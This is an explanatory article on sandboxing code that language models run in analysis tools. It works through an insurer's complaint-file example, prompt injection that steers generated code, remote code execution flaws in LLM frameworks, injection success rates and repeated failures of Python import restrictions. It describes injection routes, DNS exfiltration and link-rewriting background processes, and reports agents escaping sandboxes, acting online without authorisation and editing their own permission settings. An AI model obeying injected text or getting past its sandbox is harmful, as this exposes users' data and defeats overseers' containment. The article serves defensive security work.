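# Sandboxed code execution for LLM analysis tools: isolation, import limits and the risk of untrusted input

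## What an analysis sandbox is and what it must withstand

An analysis tool lets a large language model run code it has written, usually to compute something from data. The code runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can read, change and reach over a network, and how much memory and processor time it can use. Anyone who has uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT and asked for statistics has used such a tool, as the security company BeyondTrust noted in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026). The model writes a Python program that reads the file, the provider's machines run it, and the figures in the answer come from the program's output.

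An analysis tool runs a program seconds after the model has written it, usually without anyone checking it first, which is why it needs a sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing for AI agents (models that act through tools) as explicit limits on each component: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, and no credentials unless someone has expressly granted them. A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves to a service that its holder may use it.

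Luis Cardoso, in *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, divides a sandbox into a boundary, a policy and a lifecycle. The boundary is the line the code should be unable to cross, the policy determines what the code may access inside that boundary, and the lifecycle determines what persists between runs. Much of the trouble with analysis tools comes from combining an excellent boundary with a careless policy.

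### Why models need code

A language model produces its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, which is a poor way to add numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading 2025 models on adding pairs of random whole numbers, using 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked without code fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made errors at 20 digits. Two errors, carrying a one by mistake and misaligning the digits of the two numbers, account for 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those from GPT-5.

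Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it had a code tool, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum. It still made some errors when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result into its answer. Newer models may well add better, but training a model to predict text cannot give quite the same assurance as using a processor, which adds long whole numbers correctly every time.

The gap widens when a problem has several steps. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of prose solutions fell from 0.690 on problems with two operations to 0.110 on problems with six. Solutions in Python and in Lean, a language designed for formal proofs, stayed at or above 0.860 throughout. The benefit therefore seems to come from executing a program, whatever the language.

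Tables are harder still, because the model has to find the right cells before it can calculate. *ASTRA* (2026) reports cases in which earlier systems found the right numbers, passed them to a model as text and got the arithmetic wrong, once by more than 3,000 (48,154 against 51,596). In a counting task, a generated program got the exact number of records with an empty summary field, 26. These examples were chosen to illustrate a method's strengths. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) cites a broader result from an earlier system by the same researchers, which wrote code to answer questions about financial tables and raised exact-match accuracy from below 30% to nearly 80%. That system also rearranged the tables and supplied domain rules, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to code.

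Running code is easier to justify for charts, because a plotting library can place 2,000 data points accurately and the model only has to write the few lines that call it.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an insurer gives its staff a language model assistant with three tools. `run_python` runs code in a sandbox, `fetch_url` retrieves a web page, and `search_files` searches the insurer's internal documents. An employee uploads a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) of 2,000 complaints that members of the public typed into a form on the insurer's website. She asks which product drew the most complaints about late payment and requests a chart by month.

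The application sends the model her question and a description of the tools, and a copy of the file goes into the sandbox. In OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, any file in the model's input goes there automatically. The model then decides whether the question needs code. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the company's model Claude runs code for calculations with large numbers or many steps, for data analysis and for charts, but answers simple sums and questions about well-known facts directly.

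To answer the insurer's question, the model writes text that names the tool and contains a program, and other software runs the program. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* reconstructs how this works in ChatGPT's data analysis feature. A conversation that needs code or a file upload starts a container, a group of processes with its own separate view of the system. A small web server inside the container receives the user's files and the Python code, has the code executed and sends the result back to ChatGPT's main servers. Providers use "container" loosely, and OpenAI's documentation describes its own as a fully sandboxed virtual machine.

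The sandbox returns mostly text. Anthropic's tool returns whatever the program printed, any error messages, a return code (zero for success) and an identifier for each file the program saved in a designated output folder. Files saved elsewhere stay in the container. The model reads the printed text and errors, and if the program failed, it tries again. OpenAI describes a model that rewrites and reruns its code until it works, so one question can lead to many runs.

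The insurer's first program may well fail because the date column mixes two formats. The model will probably then print a few rows to inspect them, which puts sentences typed by strangers into its input. The corrected program prints a small table and saves a chart. The model writes its answer from the table, and the application shows the employee the answer and the chart.

A sandbox may persist after the model has answered. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer passes the identifier of an earlier one, which remains available for up to 30 days after its creation. OpenAI discards a container's data after 20 minutes without use. While a container remains available, later runs in it can access anything earlier runs left behind.

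One of the 2,000 complaints contains a line or two about a delayed claim, followed by instructions to any model that might read it.

### What a program asks of the machine

A program can open a file or contact another computer only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request to the kernel is a system call. Kernel code runs with full privileges. Cardoso explains that if the kernel code that handles a permitted call contains a bug, a program may be able to use that call to take over the machine. A sandbox's boundary therefore depends largely on which system calls the sandboxed code can make, and to which kernel.

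A program that contacts another computer by name uses the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns the name into a network address by passing the name along a chain of servers. The lookup sends the name outside the sandbox even if no connection follows.

A program can have access to a company's data even if its code contains no credentials. A cloud provider can attach permissions to the environment where code runs, which may let any code there read the company's storage. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power a program has because of where it runs. BeyondTrust found that one default role for Amazon's code interpreter included read access to every storage bucket in the customer's account, which is more access than a simple task such as averaging a column needs.

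### Where bad code comes from

Honest mistakes are the most common source of harm. Having a model write a program for an interpreter to run goes back to the program-aided language models that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program just as it runs a right one. If the insurer's program counts every complaint twice, a sandbox won't detect the error. A sandbox can contain mistakes that use up resources or destroy data, such as a loop that never ends or a command that deletes the wrong folder. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* counts at least ten documented incidents, across six AI coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026, that people have publicly attributed to agents with insufficient boundaries. Docker sells sandboxes, and coding agents on a developer's laptop can usually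 reach far more than an analysis tool can. Still, some kinds of damage occurred without an attack.

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction even though the user never gave it. The odd complaint in the insurer's file is an attempt at this. BeyondTrust built a CSV file of this kind for its tests. Once the file's contents entered the prompt, the model could treat them as part of its task and write the program the attacker wanted.

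It is hard to say how often this happens outside a laboratory. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites an April 2026 Google study that searched a large public archive of web pages and found embedded instructions ranging from pranks to attempts at stealing data. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The total can't be inferred from that percentage, findings from web pages may not apply to complaint forms, and Sophos notes that the best-known cases are research demonstrations. However, an attempt takes so little effort that an organisation which accepts text from the public should expect to receive some.

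A compromised library can do harm even when the employee's question is legitimate and the model's code is sound. Python programs load packages that other people wrote, and BeyondTrust counted more than 270 third-party dependencies in Amazon's code interpreter. If an attacker has altered one of them, the malicious code runs as soon as a program imports that package.

The remaining source is a model that exceeds its permissions while pursuing its task, without an outsider prompting it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites OpenAI's agent system, which exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox and reach the internet, and inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a testing lab, disclosed that its own research system had taken unsanctioned actions over the internet during tests of two models' hacking skills, according to Paubox's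 *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*. In both cases, the task was to break into systems. An assistant that counts late payments has much less reason to exceed its permissions, though it may run on the same model.

These sources call for different remedies. OWASP, a security organisation, lists hijacked goals, compromised suppliers and unexpected code execution as separate agent risks (TechRepublic, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*). But the sandbox itself needs a single working assumption, and for a tool that reads strangers' text, it has to be that an attacker may choose the code through prompt injection. Prasakis likewise calls the reason for an agent's hostility "immaterial" and treats the agent as fully privileged inside the sandbox. A sandbox that contains code chosen by an attacker will also contain the same code when it arrives by accident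 or through a library. The assumption still applies to a very capable model, though such a model might find flaws that an attacker writing a complaint would miss, which is a reason to patch known flaws and keep privileges few.

Most business files are more open to outside text than they look. A customer database is an internal document, but customers filled in many of its fields. There is still a case for assuming less risk in some projects, since Sophos observes that trial projects fail when their builders constrain agents until they are useless. A team that analyses only its own sensor readings, for example, may not need protection from hostile text.

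### The host, the other users and the data inside

A sandbox most obviously protects the host, the machine it runs on. Code that escapes onto the host could read its files, install software or alter the sandbox itself. Most of the engineering in this field goes into preventing such escapes.

A sandbox also protects other users. A provider may run many customers' sandboxes on one machine, so an escape from one could expose the rest. Even without an escape, according to Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?*, a runaway process that takes all the memory or processor time can bring down every other workload on the host. Anthropic accordingly limits each container to one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk. Prasakis would extend the protection to people who have never used the service, since an attacker can use a sandbox with network access to attack them.

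Designers most often forget the data inside the sandbox. The boundary does not protect this data, because the code has to read it to do its job. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, compared 14 sandbox products for coding agents and concluded that isolation protects the host from the sandbox but does not protect the sandbox's contents from code running inside it. A small virtual machine with its own kernel is a stronger boundary than an ordinary container, but they argue that it is not meaningfully more secure if both hold the same cloud credentials. They work for a security vendor, but their point follows from what a boundary is.

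Untrusted input can lead to tampering as well as theft. Park describes how injected instructions could start a background process in ChatGPT's sandbox that watches for uploaded Word and Excel documents and replaces their links with links to malicious sites. The user could then download the altered report and pass it to colleagues. This attack doesn't require escaping the sandbox, and the process can keep running for as long as the session lasts, which may be hours.

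Even careful isolation schemes can leave out the data inside the sandbox. The AI Security Institute sorts isolation for its own model tests along three axes: the tools a model may use, the host, and the network. Limits on the network will stop some data theft, but none of the axes covers what data the sandbox holds or what the code may do to it there. That is defensible when the files are mostly test material, but the insurer's sandbox holds the names and grievances of some 2,000 people. It may also come to hold internal documents if the model passes any results from `search_files` into `run_python`. Whoever wrote the hostile complaint needs no kernel flaw to get at the other complaints, because the program that counts late payments has to read them.

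## How untrusted text comes to control running code

A language model's context is a single sequence of text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and any rows a program has printed from a file. Training teaches the model to give the developer's and the user's words more weight, but nothing in the format prevents it from acting on a sentence that came from a file. If the model has an analysis tool, it can act on that sentence by running a program.

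### From a complaint to a program

Suppose the insurer's model prints the hostile complaint along with other rows after its first program fails. If the model treats the last lines of that complaint as part of its task, its next program will count late payments and also follow the instructions in those lines. The sandbox runs the whole program because it cannot distinguish the code that serves the employee from the rest. She still gets a table and a chart, and both may well be correct.

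BeyondTrust's hostile file works only if the application puts the file's text in the model's prompt. A program can process all 2,000 complaints without sending any of their text to the model, in which case it treats the attacker's instructions as ordinary data.

Security researchers call this general pattern a taint-style vulnerability, which *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes as one where untrusted input flows into a sensitive operation. In an ordinary web application, a developer can follow the input through the source code and add a check before the sensitive step. This is much harder when a model turns the input into code. A filter that searches complaints for code may find nothing, because the complaint is in English and the model writes the Python program afterward.

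Microsoft (2026) argues that a model that turns untrusted text into tool calls is working as designed, since its job is to turn language into tool calls, and that the fault lies in how much other software trusts the result. It advises treating any tool parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. In an analysis tool, that parameter is an entire program, so the advice covers all the code the model writes.

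Sometimes the attacker is the user. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems by running code that a model writes. A visitor who words a "problem" cleverly might get the model to write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. The insurer's own staff can already open the complaints, so they are less of a threat than the people who wrote them.

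### Applications that run the model's output themselves

Some applications have no sandbox. Python's `eval` and `exec` functions take text and run it as code inside the program that called them. If an application passes a model's output to either function, the resulting code has access to the application's files, credentials and network. An attacker who can steer the model can then run programs on the application's server, which security engineers call remote code execution.

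*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this problem. The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, examined 11 frameworks, libraries such as LangChain and LlamaIndex for building applications on language models. It traced calls backwards through the source code, from functions that run code to the functions that application developers call. It found 51 such chains, 44 of which could lead to arbitrary code execution. The researchers traced these to 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution (RCE) and one of which let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws.

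The researchers then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions, and attacked 17 successfully. Sixteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker's commands reach a database. The researchers had chosen these applications because they looked vulnerable, so the one-third success rate can't be taken as a rate for applications in general.

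One framework, Auto-GPT, ran its code inside a Docker container, and Liu and colleagues counted its chains as false alarms because the code could not reach the host's data. They still doubted that conventional sandboxes would suit these frameworks, because sandboxes were bulky and might break useful functions. That doubt now looks misplaced, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all run analysis code in sandboxes.

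The flaw has kept recurring. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which collects 116 vulnerabilities in and around systems that use language models, cites a 2025 case in vLLM, a program for serving models. In that case, the component that interprets tool calls from the Qwen3-Coder model allowed remote code execution.

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on prompt injection in AI tools, most of them coding agents. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the first fifteen. In two of the products, Amp and GitHub Copilot, injected text could make the agent edit its own settings and so gain permission to run further commands. Vendors fixed some of the flaws, but many were still open after 90 or 120 days. Willison suspects that fixing those would have made the tools much less useful.

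Microsoft found two flaws in its own framework, Semantic Kernel, that show how code can run where a developer doesn't expect it. The first affected a demonstration assistant that searched for hotels. The model supplied a city name, and the framework inserted it into a line of Python and evaluated it. A crafted city name could therefore start any program on the machine, even though the search tool wasn't designed to run code from a model. The framework checked the line against a list of forbidden names, but Microsoft's researchers bypassed the check. The attack required a way to inject text and an assistant that used the framework's in-memory search with default settings. MITRE's official record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), gives the flaw a severity of 10 out of 10.

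The second flaw affected an assistant that used a sandbox. Semantic Kernel could send Python code to an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud, and a helper function on the host copied finished files back. A developer had accidentally marked that function as a tool the model could call, and it accepted any destination on the host. An injected instruction could therefore make the model create a harmful file in the sandbox and save it where the host would later run it, without breaching the sandbox's isolation. Microsoft has fixed both flaws, the second mainly by no longer letting the model call the function.

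Such cases are hard to count. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found that GitHub's security advisories have no field for a model's involvement, so researchers have to classify each one by hand. In *What the 2026 agent-framework RCE wave taught us*, afadeev counts five high-severity flaws across Semantic Kernel, AutoGen Studio and the LangChain ecosystem in about two months of 2026. That is one newsletter's tally, and the burst of disclosures may be partly due to more people looking for flaws.

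### What an attacker gains from code

A hijacked model that can only write text can still mislead its reader and may leak information in its answer. Running code lets it do more, such as encode data exactly. Liu and colleagues checked whether an application really ran code by asking it for a random string's hash (a fixed-length value computed from the string) or asking it to decode text from a compact format called base85. A model without code tends to invent a plausible answer. An attacker who wants to disguise data therefore needs code, just as an analyst needs it to add long numbers. Once a program has encoded a list of customers' names, a filter that looks for names won't recognise them, but the recipient can restore every letter. Park points out that attackers can also encode the malicious code and change its appearance each time.

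A program can also repeat an action quickly. A loop can process 2,000 complaints in a moment without printing anything, whereas a model copying them into an answer would be slow and easy to notice, and would probably make mistakes.

Code can wait for a condition before it acts, as Park's link-replacing process waits for new documents. Because that process keeps running, a single injection can affect every document the user uploads later in the session.

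Finally, a program acts outside the model's own checks. A model may refuse an instruction it recognises as harmful, but it makes that judgement while reading the instruction and writing the program, not at each step as the program runs. Separate safeguards have a similar gap. Anthropic describes a product setting called auto mode that examines what tools return to the model and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. These checks happen before and after a call, and a program can make many decisions in between. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, the program collected new commands from outside while it ran, over a DNS channel that Amazon has since closed, so reviewing the program's text beforehand would not have revealed those commands.

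### How often injection succeeds

Developers have become better at training models to ignore injected instructions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the company's tests of the model, gives results from a 2026 benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

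Weaker models can be much easier to hijack. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% of the time against Luna, the two other variants of GPT-5.6, so a company that sends bulk data work to a cheaper model may lose a good deal of protection. This is also changing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

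An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate of each one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 - (1 - p)^k. With a p of 1% and 100 attempts, that is about 63%. Anyone can fill in the insurer's complaint form, and the form itself doesn't limit a person to one complaint.

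Real attempts are not independent, though. The table compares published measurements with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, come from a different Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
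|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula overestimates every time because successes cluster. Some situations are easy to exploit, while in others attacks hardly ever succeed, however often an attacker tries. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios.

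If a hypothetical injection always works on one application in a hundred and never on the rest, its average success rate is 1%. A hundred attempts against one randomly chosen application still have only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be about 63% if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success.

The formula can also underestimate, because attackers learn from their failures. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Rehberger then designed an attack for that target, without telling the model to do anything harmful, and it succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

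However, Anthropic rightly notes that its coding and computer tests let the attacker prepare on the test scenarios themselves, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target works and is more likely to be detected after repeated attempts. Someone writing to the insurer, for example, can't see how its assistant reacts to each complaint. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about how quickly a small rate can grow, but it is a poor forecast.

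A measured attack success rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. With auto mode on, Opus 5 resisted all ten prompt injection attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented this as a possible solution, but also noted OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successful attacks would be statistically compatible with a weakness in about 2% of real scenarios. The result also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

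None of these results measures how often attacks succeed against an analysis tool that reads a stranger's spreadsheet, and success rates vary greatly with the setting. The news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while in a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Buyers also can't easily compare vendors. VentureBeat found that in safety documents from the first half of 2026, Anthropic published results for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection test.

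### When running code is harmless

One reasonable objection is that a hijacked program cannot leak private data if the data is public and the sandbox has no outside connection. Liu and colleagues support part of this objection, since they found that their attacks had limited impact when the code could not reach an outside network. Code can also make an analysis safer, because a program can count the complaints and return a few numbers, while a model working without code has to read them, including the hostile one.

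The first half of the objection holds if the sandbox contains only the public data, with no credentials or files left over from other work, and if every way out is blocked, including DNS lookups and helper functions like the one in Semantic Kernel. The results also must not reach more powerful tools unless the system tracks which data came from strangers. Even then, an injected instruction can change a number in the results. A wrong count in an exploratory chart may not matter much, but public data can also support expensive decisions.

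Keeping raw data out of the context works if the model can write its program from a trusted description of the table, such as the names and types of its columns. Text from the rows can still enter the context through error messages and results. When a program fails to convert a date, the error message often includes the value it could not read. If customers type the product's name themselves, a table of counts by product will repeat whatever they typed. The insurer could offer a fixed list of products, return only numbers and known labels, and reduce each error to its type and row number. This would make debugging slower, because the model could no longer look at the rows that caused errors.

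A file can also attack the software that opens it, without involving the model. In June 2024 Park's team uploaded to ChatGPT an Excel file containing a crafted hyperlink, which caused an error that the sandbox's software failed to handle. Hiding the file's rows from the model would not have prevented the error. A patch followed that December.

The employee's question is harder to handle because answering it requires deciding which complaints concern late payment. A program can search for the words "late" and "payment", but it will miss the customer who wrote that she was still waiting for her money. If the model reads the complaints instead, the hostile text is back in its context. The insurer could have a separate model read them, with no tools, one complaint at a time, and allow it to answer only yes or no. The hostile complaint could still cause a wrong count, but it could not control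 what code the program contains.

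## Import restrictions and other limits inside the language

To count complaints, the insurer's programs need arithmetic and a way to read a table, but not a network library. Python programs get most of their abilities by importing libraries, so a developer who expects hostile code might let these programs import a few harmless ones and block the rest. An import restriction needs no virtual machine, adds almost no delay and may take only a page or two of code, but it has been failing as a security boundary for more than twenty years.

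### From source text to a restricted program

Python normally turns a program's text into a syntax tree, in which every import, function call and arithmetic operation is a separate node. It then compiles the tree into bytecode, a compact form of the program that the interpreter executes. Limits inside the language intervene in these steps.

RestrictedPython, a tool for web applications whose users write their own scripts, replaces Python's compiler with one that rejects language features outside a permitted subset. Python ordinarily gives every program a set of built-in functions, including one that opens files. RestrictedPython provides shorter sets, and the developer decides which functions the program receives. The developer can also substitute guarded versions of the operations that import a library or that read and change an object's attributes (the values and functions attached to it).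 The interpreter then runs the accepted program in the same process as the application.

If `run_python` worked this way, it would accept a program that imports `math` and reject one that imports `socket`, Python's standard module for network connections. A program that called `open` to read a file would get an error, because that name would no longer be defined.

A program can assemble a name from pieces while it runs, so checking its text beforehand isn't enough. RestrictedPython's developers say restricted compilation alone is "not sufficient as a sandbox environment", because the program can still call every library. The replaced functions and guards have to impose the remaining limits.

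### Why removing a name does not remove the thing

Everything a Python program handles is an object, including numbers, text, functions and errors. Each object links to its class, which defines what the object can do. A class links to its parent classes and to the classes derived from it. A function links to the module that defines it, and an error links to the functions that were running when it occurred. Following these links is called introspection, and debuggers, testing tools and many libraries depend on it.

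Making the name `open` unavailable to a program leaves the function itself in memory, because the application still needs it. The program may be able to reach the function another way, by starting from a harmless object and following a chain of references.

Once the program has reached the function, the only remaining check is whether the kernel allows the process to open the file. The kernel cannot distinguish a request from the application's own code from one made by a program that a stranger influenced. The restricted program therefore has the same access as the application, which is ambient authority on a small scale.

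A developer can block the links too, but there are many of them, legitimate programs use some of them, and new versions of Python add more. The interpreter is another weak point because it is a large program written in C, where a single memory error can bypass every rule about names. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, quotes Victor Stinner, a Python developer, warning that a sandbox exposes far more code than it seems to. Python's text type alone is about 20,000 lines of C, and almost every useful program needs text.

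### Python's own attempts

Python's developers once provided a way to restrict code, intended for programs like Grail, a web browser written in Python that could download and run small Python programs from anywhere on the internet. Python's old documentation describes the aim as a "padded cell" in which trusted code could confine untrusted code.

Python's *rexec* module permitted 18 built-in modules and withheld three built-in functions, including the one that opens files. It supplied a limited replacement for that function, which by default prevented a program from writing files but let it read any file, a permissive default for untrusted code. The module also did not limit how much memory or processor time a program could use.

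Python 2.2 then changed how classes work to improve the language, and as a side effect opened new routes around the lists. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), announced in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* that he would disable the module because it had serious security problems that the developers lacked the resources to fix. He considered the new holes "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through", and urged anyone using the module on anonymously submitted code to stop immediately. Python 3 removed the module. Anyone who restricts a language from within while it is still being developed has to check every new version for new ways around the restrictions.

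A developer known as Tav wrote a small sandbox that hid sensitive attributes and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner thought the idea was worth saving, and in 2010 he added more protections in a project called pysandbox. After three years he declared it "broken by design". *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) lists the vulnerabilities found in that time. The first appeared three months after release, another came just after he had fixed it, and more followed seven months later. When a security challenge targeted pysandbox in 2013, participants found two more in less than a day.

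One of those two convinced Stinner. Pysandbox blocked the functions that open files, but sandboxed code could still make an unrelated built-in function reveal a file's contents in an error message. He concluded that blocking the obvious functions is useless if unrelated ones give indirect access to the same thing. He also argued that the code a security product depends on must be small enough to audit carefully. Pysandbox depended on all of Python's core, where two directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C.

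The protections had also stopped programs from deleting dictionary entries, a basic Python operation, and Stinner judged pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than "1+(2*3)". Companies had nevertheless asked him about using it in production. He advised putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox, such as one that uses the Linux kernel to limit the process's system calls.

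RestrictedPython has lasted longer, with releases going back to 2004 and a new one in May 2026. Its developers state on its front page that it "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment", and describe it as a way to define a subset of Python for programs that run in a trusted environment. Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* suggests such a subset for cases where the untrusted code has a strictly defined job. This would suit a formula that calculates one field of a web page, but not an analysis tool, which is useful because it can run whatever program a question requires.

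### A permitted library brings everything it can do

Even an in-language limit that no code could bypass would have to allow the libraries the insurer's program needs. For most questions about tables, those include pandas, the standard Python library for working with them. Pandas can read and write files. Its function for reading CSV files accepts web addresses, so a program can use it to send a request over the network. Pandas can also load pickles, which are files that store Python objects, and loading a pickle can run code that someone has placed in it.

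An import list that allows only pandas still permits file access, network access and, through pickles, the execution of unchecked code. The restrictions also usually apply only to the model's program. Pandas itself runs as ordinary Python and imports modules that the list forbids.

Hugging Face's *Python code executors* warns about using pickles with smolagents, the company's library for building agents that act by writing Python. The library can send code to a remote sandbox, and by default it now exchanges data with that sandbox only in JSON, a text format that cannot contain code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes an earlier flaw, from 2025, in which the remote execution software loaded pickles without proper checks, allowing attackers to run their own code.

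Less powerful libraries can also be risky. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* points out that Python's `random` module can give access to potentially harmful modules that it uses internally. A program allowed to use Pillow, an image library, could fill the disk with thousands of pictures without breaking any import rules.

GitLab also lists a 2026 report that programs in smolagents' restricted environment could use a web library for server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on their behalf, often to internal addresses they can't reach. Whether this is a flaw in smolagents is debatable, since the library isn't on Hugging Face's documented default import list, and a developer who allows a web library is also allowing web requests.

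A developer could in principle allow some pandas functions and block others, but that would mean reviewing hundreds of functions, many of which accept several kinds of input, and repeating the review at each upgrade.

### How smolagents and n8n fared

smolagents comes with a local executor that restricts more than imports. It builds the syntax tree and then carries out each operation itself, so the program never goes to Python's ordinary interpreter. Any operation that Hugging Face hasn't explicitly defined causes an error. The documentation for version 1.13.0 shows a default list of 11 permitted modules, such as `math`, `statistics` and `datetime`, to which developers can add others. The executor also caps the total number of operations, and stops a `while` loop after a million rounds. A later safety layer, which Hugging Face announced in a post, inspects every value that an operation returns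 and blocks dangerous functions and modules.

This new interpreter still works on ordinary Python objects and calls ordinary Python libraries, so a program can still follow the links between objects. NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of known flaws, describes how attackers could use permitted modules and functions in version 1.14.0 to run arbitrary code on the host. Hugging Face fixed this in version 1.17.0. In March 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* recorded that the fix for a different 2025 flaw was incomplete and that an exploit was public. VulDB, which registered CVE-2026-4963, rated it only medium, at 5.3 out of 10, and reported that the vendor had not responded.

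Hugging Face has weakened its security claims about the interpreter. An early version of its security guide described the interpreter as "designed for security", though not completely secure. By version 1.13.0, the company had added that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. Its 2026 documentation for version 1.26.0 states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs developers with untrusted code to a remote executor.

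Hugging Face also reported using the executor for many purposes without observing damage. That is decent evidence that the executor copes with ordinary mistakes, but it is little evidence about attacks unless someone was attacking it. The guide for version 1.13.0 says that targeted attacks of this kind require a compromised model. Yet it also lists prompt injection among the ways malicious code can arrive, and an uncompromised model can write the same program after reading a complaint that contains an injected prompt.

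n8n, a platform for automating business processes, is a more instructive case because escapes continued after the company replaced its sandbox. Users can add a step that runs Python code. One version of this step used Pyodide, a build of Python for WebAssembly, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) describes a flaw that let a logged-in user run commands on the host. According to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, n8n addressed the flaw with a separate component called a task runner, which it presented as "a more secure isolation model" and made the default from version 2.0.0.

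Researchers soon escaped the task runner's restrictions as well. NIST's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail* describes a January 2026 escape that used two ordinary Python features, text formatting and error handling. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) followed on 4 February. NIST's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* followed three weeks later and attributes the flaw to insufficient restriction of certain built-in Python objects, the same kind of weakness that had defeated pysandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) recorded further escapes in May and June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* reports that the January research also broke n8n's restrictions on JavaScript, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the Python flaw.

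An attacker needed an account on the n8n system to exploit the Python flaws, and most of the records specify permission to create or edit workflows. A member of the public would not normally have either. In an analysis tool, however, prompt injection can put a stranger in much the same position as that user by letting them influence the code it runs.

The restriction inside the language failed wherever the task runner was, but the damage depended largely on the runner's location. In the default "internal" mode, an attacker who escaped could take over the whole n8n host. In "external" mode, the runner has its own container, and GitLab notes that the February escape reached no further than that container. NIST warns that an attacker might still reach or affect other tasks on the same runner.

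### Starting from a language without powers

All these projects started with a full language and tried to remove its dangerous parts. The alternative is to build a small language that never had any. If its designer overlooks a function, the program only lacks a feature, which users will notice and complain about, whereas overlooking a function when cutting down a full language leaves the program with a power it should not have.

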